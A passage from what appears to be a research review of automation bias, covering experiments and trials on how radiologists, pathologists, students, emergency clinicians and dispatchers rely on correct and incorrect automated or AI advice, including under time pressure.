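| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These drops are not comparable with Goddard's 12 points, because her baseline was clinicians working without the computer's output, whereas the baseline here is readers' accuracy on images with a correct suggestion. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. There is no figure for how they would have rated the same images alone.

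Advice from language models can mislead doctors too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, to two groups. One group could consult a model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Sánchez reports that the second group reasoned less accurately, although nobody had to consult the model. Because both groups had access to a model, the trial measures the effect of its errors, not whether the physicians would have done better without it. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

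It is uncertain how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. But Romeo and Conti review a financial game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, even when it contradicted other information they had.

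Several studies have found no general automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) in which people decided whether to end teachers' contracts. The participants did not generally follow the algorithm, but they were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one. If dispatchers used software this way, their overall rate of agreement might seem acceptable even though they accepted low priorities too easily for some groups of callers.

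### Saved effort and divided attention

One explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can, and accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. If so, people should skip difficult checks more often. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, most of them saw an automatic diagnosis, which they could check by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The drop is small, though in the expected direction, perhaps because the researchers had explicitly told them to check.

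After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students using the aid followed it, depending on the version. Only one of the 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to detect the error.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had seen. Five had followed the aid despite opening all the necessary readings, and four of them could not report those readings correctly. Three said that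 the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

A computer log showing that a dispatcher opened the caller's full record before approving a low priority is weak evidence that the review was meaningful, because 11 of those 18 students would have passed the same check. Auditors might learn more from the time spent on each item, especially if it never rises when the record and the priority disagree.

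Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute most automation bias to people shifting their attention from automated work to something else. The evidence that this improves their other work is mixed. In Manzey's experiment, students had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute while handling faults, and those with the most automated aid immediately got better at recording them. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid were no better than those without it at following a target with a joystick, and found the work just as difficult. Some of the attention they withdrew from the gauges may not have gone to anything else. Romeo and Conti note that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, and that mental load seems to matter more than the number of tasks.

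### Trust and responsibility

People also learn to trust a system that keeps being right. Manzey's second experiment partly supports this explanation. At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once, at the start. After that early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost everything.

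However, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. Among those who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and three of 22 when it came after 20. The numbers are small, but they suggest that never having seen the system fail matters more than how long it has worked well. The sessions lasted two hours at most, so they can't show how a dispatcher would respond after two years of using a reliable system.

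People can rely too much on a system without overestimating its accuracy. Students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, though students who gave lower estimates made fewer errors.

A reviewer may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision. Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. The more strongly they agreed, the more wrong instructions they had followed. The correlation was 0.66, stronger than for any other attitude she measured. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain what they had already done.

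If shared responsibility causes the bias, making people answer for their decisions should reduce it. Mosier and colleagues tried this with pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. But Romeo and Conti report that in hiring, stressing people's responsibility did not make them check recommendations more closely.

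Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The study gave no clear evidence that a second person reduces errors by catching what the first misses, or increases them by making both feel less responsible. The second member of each pair, the co-pilot, was also doing multiplication problems, much as a second dispatcher would have her own calls to handle. A service may gain very little from adding a second reviewer who isn't given time to look.

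### Is it a bias to follow a system that is usually right?

Suppose software assigns the right priority to 94% of calls, and a dispatcher working alone assigns it to 84%. If she cannot tell which of the software's priorities are wrong, she should accept them all. She will then make commission errors on 6% of calls, whereas she would have got 16% wrong on her own. It would be unfair to call each of those commission errors a bias, because accepting the software's priorities was the best policy available to her.

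Most reviewers can find out more, at a price. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check would reveal this, *L* is the harm that correcting the error would prevent, and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose the software gives one call in 20 too low a priority, a two-minute check finds half of these errors, and each correction saves a patient two hours of waiting. The average check then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 120 = 3 minutes, more than the two it takes. If the software were wrong only once in 50 calls, the average saving would be 1.2 minutes, and checking every call would lose time. A minute of waiting obviously isn't equally harmful to every patient, so she might still check calls about chest pain and leave those about sprained ankles.

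The value of *p* should also depend on the case in front of her. When a patient is grey and sweating, the chance that "Level III" is wrong is far higher than the software's average error rate. It is reasonable to follow a good system until there is evidence against it, but a reviewer is biased if she doesn't look for evidence that is easy to get, or doesn't respond to it. By this standard, many of Manzey's students were biased, because they had already made the effort to open the readings but didn't use what was on the screen. Skitka's students had a better reason for not checking, since they had to look away from a moving target to read a gauge. Their scores suggest that, if they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five before they did better without it.

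People can also rely on a good system too little. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone, but they suggest, among other explanations, that physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

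### What laboratory error rates do to the numbers

Most of these experiments use far more wrong advice than a working system would give, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. In an ECG experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018), which Romeo and Conti review, half of the single automated diagnoses were wrong.

This greatly inflates the total harm. With 30% wrong suggestions, Dratsch's inexperienced readers would rate 0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%, or about 62%, of images correctly. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 2% of the time, they would get about 78% right, almost as many as if it were never wrong. By Goddard's pooled figures, if software gave wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 calls, reviewers would make about 27 wrong decisions on those calls instead of 21. The six extra errors could be six missed heart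 attacks, but correct advice on the other 950 calls might easily prevent more than six mistakes.

It is less clear whether the frequent errors in experiments also exaggerate how readily people follow each piece of wrong advice, and they may understate it. One early failure made Manzey's students much more careful, so staff whose software almost never fails could be more vulnerable than people in an experiment. On the other hand, Dratsch's radiologists may have followed wrong advice more readily because they had seen ten correct suggestions in a row and no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

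Studies of real care show both harm and benefit. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for the rhythm or to prevent blood clots. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and there was no increase in cancers that came to light between screenings. Some of those radiologists probably followed wrong suggestions too, but the programme still found more cancers with 44% less reading work.

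## Does time pressure make reviewers rely more on the system?

Time pressure made people rely more on automated advice in some experiments, had no clear effect in others, and made them rely on it less in at least one. The effect seems to depend on how good the advice is, whether people see it before forming their own view, how easily they can check it, and whether time is short for each case or for the work as a whole.

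Relying more on the software under time pressure is sometimes reasonable. In the earlier example, a dispatcher's two-minute check saved patients an average of three minutes' waiting. If three more callers are waiting for her, the same check adds six minutes to their combined wait, which is more than it saves. A hurried check is also less likely to find an error. Unless something about the case worries her, she should accept the priority and take the next call.

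### Good advice and bad advice

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

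An invented example shows how the same change in behaviour can help or harm. Suppose a reviewer working at her own pace gets 85% of cases right alone and accepts the aid's answer half the time. In a hurry she gets only 75% right alone, and accepts the aid's answer 80% of the time. Let *r* be how often she accepts the aid's answer, *a* the aid's accuracy and *h* her own. If she accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, then

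share of cases right = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*.

| | Aid right in 95% of cases | Aid right in 65% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with enough time | 90% | 75% |
| Reviewer in a hurry | 91% | 67% |

With the good aid, the hurried reviewer does slightly better than she did with more time, even though her own judgement is worse. If she had accepted the aid's answer in only half the cases, as before, she would have got 85% right.

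People with plenty of time may second-guess good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an earlier result by Rice and Keller, in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and matched or beat it. In the 2013 experiment, which varied how hard the targets were to find, time pressure helped less when they were easy. This makes sense, because people can find an easy target themselves even in a hurry. Similarly, a hurried call taker has more to gain from a good alert when a stroke shows only in a slightly slurred word than when a caller says that his wife isn't breathing.

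In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no evidence that time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with either five or ten seconds for each bag. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it they searched. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated in advance whether there was a threat. Participants got 90.4% of bags right with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and the aid did not significantly change the size of this drop.

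Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's time limits were much tighter and may have left people no choice but to rely on the aid. They also note that their own aid was only moderately reliable. Participants did slightly better alone (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so it was sensible not to depend on it too much. The aid's limited reliability explains the unhurried group's behaviour better than the hurried group's. On a measure of how well someone tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, the aid scored 2.59, the unhurried participants, who had ten seconds, scored 2.81, and the hurried participants, who had five, scored 1.96. The hurried participants would probably have done better by following the aid more closely, so they may have relied on it too little.

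In this experiment, a bag counted as safe if the participant didn't answer in time. Time pressure mainly increased the number of missed weapons, and some of those misses may have happened only because the participant ran out of time. A ranked queue in emergency response has a similar default, because the software's priority stands if nobody reviews it. A shortage of time can therefore make a service depend more on its software even if the reviewers trust it no more than before.

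### Seeing the advice first

Rieger and Manzey (2022) had already studied the same task in two experiments. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after people had inspected the bag themselves, and the shorter limit harmed performance only for those working without an aid.

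Unlike Rice's drone experiment, neither of these studies found that time pressure improved overall performance, even with the highly reliable aid. In most conditions, the person and the aid together also did worse than the aid alone. An aid can therefore reduce the effect of time pressure even when the person using it doesn't get the full benefit of its accuracy.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave online participants a logic puzzle in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. To compare the two orders, they showed some participants an AI's recommendation straight away, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer. With enough time, participants could work out the best medicine themselves from the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60%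 of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned orange and then red, but they could carry on after it reached zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the AI's advice first, they followed poor recommendations slightly more often with timers (56%) than without (51%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The design may have hidden an effect, because people who had worked with a timer kept up a similar pace after it was removed, which means the blocks without timers weren't free of time pressure. If dispatchers behave the same way, habits they pick up during a rush could last into quieter hours.

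For the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 people one 20-minute session, either with or without timers. The scores below give half a mark for the second-best medicine.

| | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
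| Advice after own answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

This time the increase for people who saw the advice first, from 41% to 59%, was significant, while the increase for people who answered first was smaller and less certain. Another group, which received a random mix of advice first, advice after and no advice, followed poor advice a little less often with the timer than without. These percentages include people who would have chosen the same poor medicine without the advice.

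People who saw the advice first scored 11 points more than people with no advice when there was no timer, and 23 points more when there was one. Time pressure made people follow more bad advice, but it also roughly doubled the benefit of having advice, because people working alone did so badly in a hurry. An evaluator who counted only commission errors would have missed this benefit, which was larger than the harm.

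Participants also differed widely from one another. Those who often followed poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. The half that followed it less often did better with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone, even under time pressure. The other half did no better than the AI alone when hurried. The same shortage of time might therefore affect a service's reviewers very differently.

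Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two periods that most experiments treat as one. People always answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. The researchers varied how long people had to look at the problem before answering and how long they had to weigh the suggestion afterwards. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. The effect of less time before the first answer depended on the task. With less time to weigh the suggestion, people followed the AI less. They generally stuck to their first answers and needed time to be persuaded.

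This looks like the opposite of what happened to the people who saw the alien advice first, but the two results would both make sense if people in a hurry tend to stay close to where they started. They have too little time to move away from the software's answer if they saw it first, or towards it if they began with their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Swaroop and colleagues expected it to make people follow bad advice more often under pressure. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which giving people more time reduced their anchoring on an AI's prediction.

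A rushed triage nurse who sees "Level III" before she has looked up at the patient is therefore at risk of a commission error. If she must record her own level first and then has only a moment to consider the software's, she is more at risk of under-reliance. Asking for her judgement first may still be worthwhile, but she also needs time afterwards to change her mind. The explanation would not predict the small rise in following poor advice among people who had answered the alien puzzles first, although their hurried first answers may have been worse and matched the AI's mistakes more often.

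### Pathologists against a ten-second clock

Professionals may respond differently from online volunteers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment.

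Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert switched sides to agree with it. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The harmful switches were about 7% of the judgements made with the AI, close to the low end of the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in other medical work. They were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 judgements each.

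Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more frequent, but it may have made them worse. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 judgements, and the errors varied widely (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

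There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure across all their judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), used a variant of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. The experts' average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. However, the variant ignores the direction in which people move. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then answers 20%. She has moved away from the AI, but her score is 0.33, the same as if she had moved a third of the way towards it. People who answer more erratically under time pressure could therefore seem more reliant on the AI than they are.

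A second calculation by Rosbach and colleagues avoids this problem by estimating how much the final answer depended on the AI's figure and how much on the expert's own earlier figure. The weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without time pressure to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. No expert judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 harmful reversals may be ordinary changes of mind.

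The AI still helped on average, reducing the experts' mean error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. As in the alien puzzles, the gain was larger under time pressure, but here the difference between the two gains was not significant.

A third paper on the same 28 experts, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), found that they followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their own wrong estimate. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI's figure more weight in general and were less influenced by whether it agreed with them. This could help a dispatcher who has misjudged a call if the software is right, but it could be dangerous if the software is wrong in some other way.

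### Short of time on each case, or all night

A countdown limits the time a reviewer can spend on each case, while a staff shortage limits the total time she has for all of them. Suppose she has 60 cases to check in an hour. With a limit of one minute per case, she can't spend longer on a case that looks strange. If only the hour is fixed, she can pass 50 clear cases in 30 seconds each and spend three and a half minutes on each of the other ten.

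That freedom helps only if she can tell which ten need the time. If she uses the software's ranking to choose them, the cases it has wrongly ranked low will get the least attention. She also loses that freedom when cases arrive faster than she can clear them. Rosbach and colleagues say their result may not hold in ordinary pathology, partly because time pressure there comes from the number of samples rather than from a countdown.

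The effect of time pressure also depends on how long a check takes. Participants in the alien experiment had all the information they needed on the screen, so even when hurried they could do part of the reasoning. The flood coordinator has nine seconds per message, which is too little time for a phone call. Unless she sets other messages aside, she can only accept the ranking or guess, so her reliance on the software has little to do with her psychology.

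Two experiments with language models in 2026 limited the time for a whole task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as members of a city council. Each had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the local water, using seven documents of varying relevance and honesty. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from the start. Others could use it only in the last third of the time, and others could not use it at all.

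With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who could use it only in the first third averaged 3.80, on a score given mainly for valid arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who had begun by themselves tended to do better. The extra 20 minutes improved their essays a great deal, but made only a modest difference to people who had started with the chatbot. The chatbot did not misrepresent the documents in the researchers' tests, so the experiment does not measure how readily people follow wrong advice. It does suggest that giving reviewers more time may achieve little if they begin with the machine's answer and don't move away from it.

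In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance programmers either one or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded every step and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so a programmer who took 55 steps for work that would otherwise have taken 100 scores 0.45. The average score was significantly higher for programmers with one hour (0.451) than for those with four (0.308).

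More common measures did not show a clear effect of time pressure. The one-hour group's finished programs contained a higher share of AI-written code (15% compared with 5%), but the difference was not quite significant, and the two groups reported almost the same mental effort. Programmers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well, except for some who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar work. The study is weaker evidence on time pressure than it seems, because Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as established that people rely more on tools when time is short, and used the result to show that their score works.

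Even so, the experiment suggests that a dispatcher with a long queue might stop reading transcripts and read only the software's summaries. An emergency service could easily miss that the software had taken over part of her review, because she might still override the same share of priorities as before.

### From the laboratory to the control room

The laboratory time limits are plausible for some reviews. A reviewer facing thousands of flood messages might have ten seconds for each, and a written message, like a bag or a tissue image, presents all its information at once. An emergency call, however, lasts minutes, during which the caller adds new facts and the call taker can ask a question that changes the assessment. People working against a countdown also know exactly how much time they have, which a dispatcher rarely does.

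Stress may affect reviewers in ways that a time limit alone does not. Hou and colleagues, who interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians, describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The clinicians interviewed also spoke of tunnel vision and of falling back on their training. If dispatchers respond in the same way, they might still make drilled checks under stress, such as always asking about breathing, but fail to notice when something doesn't fit. However, Hou and colleagues also report that stress can sharpen attention in people who feel able to cope, and that stressed people sometimes reject correct solutions, which would lead to under-reliance.

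The effects of noise and fatigue are harder to judge. A call taker who can barely hear the caller has less evidence of her own, so she may rely more on the text in front of her, even though the software has the same poor audio. The luggage experiment lasted about an hour and each alien session 20 minutes, too short to show what happens ten hours into a night shift. Rosbach and colleagues mention sleep, mood, physical condition and relations with colleagues among the pressures missing from their timed experiment.

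Fear of blame could make a reviewer rely more or less on the system. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people making decisions with AI advice under higher and lower stakes. Those facing higher stakes took longer and tended to follow wrong advice more often, though the difference was not significant. In emergency work, the effect probably depends on which mistakes people are blamed for. A dispatcher whose managers question every override has a reason to agree with the software even when she has plenty of time. One who expects to be blamed for any missed heart attack may upgrade calls that the software ranked correctly.

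Most participants in these experiments were novices, online volunteers, programmers or pathologists. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is closer to emergency response because it tested AI support with emergency medicine providers making time-critical decisions about trauma patients.

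## How do emergency staff respond to AI advice, and do their decisions improve?

Emergency staff often follow their own judgement when it conflicts with software advice, even when the advice is right. AI advice improved doctors' decisions in a trauma experiment but made no clear difference to how many cardiac arrests Danish dispatchers recognised. In a third study, biased advice made clinicians' decisions less fair.

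### Injured children and a running clock

For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and colleagues recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma staff from six US health systems. Each participant listened to reports on 12 simulated injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The reports lasted about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

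Participants had no AI support for three of the children. For another three, a screen summarised the findings as the report mentioned them. For the remaining six, the screen also showed, at the end of the report, an estimated risk and a recommendation on each treatment. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made three of every 12 wrong, always in borderline cases.

Participants made the right decision about 64% of the time with the summary and recommendations, and 56% of the time with either the summary alone or no support. The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), but the difference between recommendations and the summary alone was not statistically significant. Participants took no longer to decide with AI support than without it.

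The researchers also recorded when each participant chose or changed an answer, which shows what happened when the advice was wrong.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before the recommendation appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Already had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Changed a wrong answer to the right one | 15 | 1 |
| First answered after the recommendation, correctly | 29 | 6 |
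| Already had a wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, or first answered wrongly, after the recommendation | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total decisions | 306 | 102 |

Of the 34 wrong answers that followed a wrong recommendation, 26 were already on the screen when it appeared. Only two participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six more gave a wrong first answer after seeing the advice. Wrong advice therefore caused at most eight commission errors in the 71 decisions where participants stayed long enough to see it. Under-reliance was more common. Participants had 66 wrong answers on the screen when a correct recommendation appeared, and they changed only 15.

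This is probably largely because the advice came late. In about half of all decisions, participants had chosen an answer before hearing the physical examination findings. Cao's volunteers also tended to keep their first answers when they had little time to weigh a suggestion. A system that gave its recommendation earlier might correct more mistakes, but it would have less information and might cause more commission errors.

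Twelve participants said they had ignored the system's recommendations. Several of them said the advice lacked nuance or that nobody had told them how the system was trained. One surgeon trusted colleagues because he or she knew how they had trained. Others worried about the legal consequences if they overrode a recommendation and the patient then did badly.

The corrections in the table can explain only part of the improvement. Participants changed 16 of the 408 decisions from wrong to right after seeing a recommendation, or about four percentage points, but the gain over no support was more than eight points. Some of the remaining gain may have come from people who waited for the advice before answering, and some may be due to chance.

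### Meeting the software halfway

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues measured how far doctors move towards advice in a different kind of triage, for intensive care. Thirty-two doctors at a Vienna hospital read the records of 59 real, critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of surviving with intensive care. They then saw an estimate they believed came from an AI system, reread the record and gave a final figure. They also decided which patients should get intensive care, assuming the pandemic had left too few beds.

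The median weight of advice was 0.33, meaning that a typical doctor moved a third of the way from their initial answer to the software's. In 30% of cases the doctor didn't move at all, and in the rest the median was 0.5, or halfway. Moving halfway is an odd way to treat advice about a patient. If the software has detected a failing kidney that the doctor overlooked, the doctor should move most of the way, and if it has misread the record, the doctor shouldn't move at all.

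For about half the patients, the system also showed which factors had supposedly influenced its estimate. Some of these factors were fictional, with values the researchers had generated at random. The explanations made no significant difference to the weight of advice (0.31 with them and 0.35 without). However, when the researchers asked again after the experiment, the doctors remembered trusting the system more when it gave explanations (7 out of 10, compared with 4 without). A service that surveyed its staff about trust could therefore wrongly conclude that explanations had changed their decisions.

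The sessions typically lasted three hours, much longer than most of the laboratory tasks. The doctors spent less time on each patient as they went on, but their weight of advice stayed about the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that tiredness alone makes people rely on software, though reading records for three hours is easier than working a night shift.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

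The best-known trial of AI advice in a working control room took place at Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle at once.

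Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15), and the counts are compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about two percentage points to a rise of about seven. With or without the alert, dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest and were about equally likely to start instructing the caller in chest compressions.

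Across all the calls it processed, the program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. In the trial, it raised its alerts about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

However, only 17.8% of the program's alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Dispatchers could also hear the caller, who might have just said that the patient was talking. An alert was therefore weak evidence to them, but accepting it meant sending a full emergency team immediately. The instructions didn't offer a smaller step, such as asking again whether the patient was breathing normally.

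The service as a whole might still have gained if its dispatchers had followed more of the alerts. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts concerned calls that got an ambulance with lights and sirens anyway. Following every alert would have added 1,519 such responses, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many services would accept that increase if they had the vehicles. But dispatchers could not have worked this out from their own shifts, where they saw mostly false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving dispatchers more training on the program, and they also want its alerts to be more specific.

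The trial had little chance of finding a modest benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The program mostly raised alerts for arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway.

The trial also provides little evidence about automation bias. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. These exclusions don't make the comparison of recognition rates unfair, since an alert can't change whether the patient's heart has stopped. But they removed the calls where the program was wrong. A commission error here would be a dispatcher following a mistaken alert and sending a cardiac arrest team to someone who had fainted. To measure such errors, the researchers would have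 had to compare how often dispatchers sent these teams unnecessarily with and without a visible alert, and the main analysis left out the calls needed to do that.

The trial also did not measure omission errors, because it included only calls that triggered an alert. The program missed about 165 of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, and a dispatcher who relied on it might have been slower to suspect those. During the trial, dispatchers had good reason not to be reassured by a blank screen, because the computer withheld half the alerts. In ordinary use, a blank screen would mean that the program had found nothing, and dispatchers might become less vigilant.

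### Biased advice about police

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) studied advice that was systematically wrong about groups of people, whereas the advice in the Copenhagen trial was often wrong about individual callers. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

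The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Different participants therefore read about the same crisis with only the man's described identity changed. If participants sent the police more often to one group, identity must have been the reason, and the researchers could detect this without deciding the right response to any call.

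Some participants had no advice. The others saw the output of a language model, which for half of them was biased towards suggesting the police for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive advice named an action, with a message such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Descriptive advice only flagged a risk of violence, and the participant had to decide what to do about it.

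The table shows clinicians' results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means clinicians called the police more readily. For example, if they called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

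| Advice | African-American compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Advised to call police compared with not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Prescriptive, unbiased | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74* |
| Prescriptive, biased | 1.54* | 1.49* | 2.82* |
| Descriptive, unbiased | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57* |
| Descriptive, biased | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without advice, clinicians treated the groups alike. With biased prescriptive advice, both clinicians and participants without clinical training (1.55 and 1.72) became more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men. Clinicians followed instructions from the biased model as readily as those from the unbiased one. This is understandable, because a person who reads eight calls, each about a different man, has almost no way to notice that the advice depends on race.

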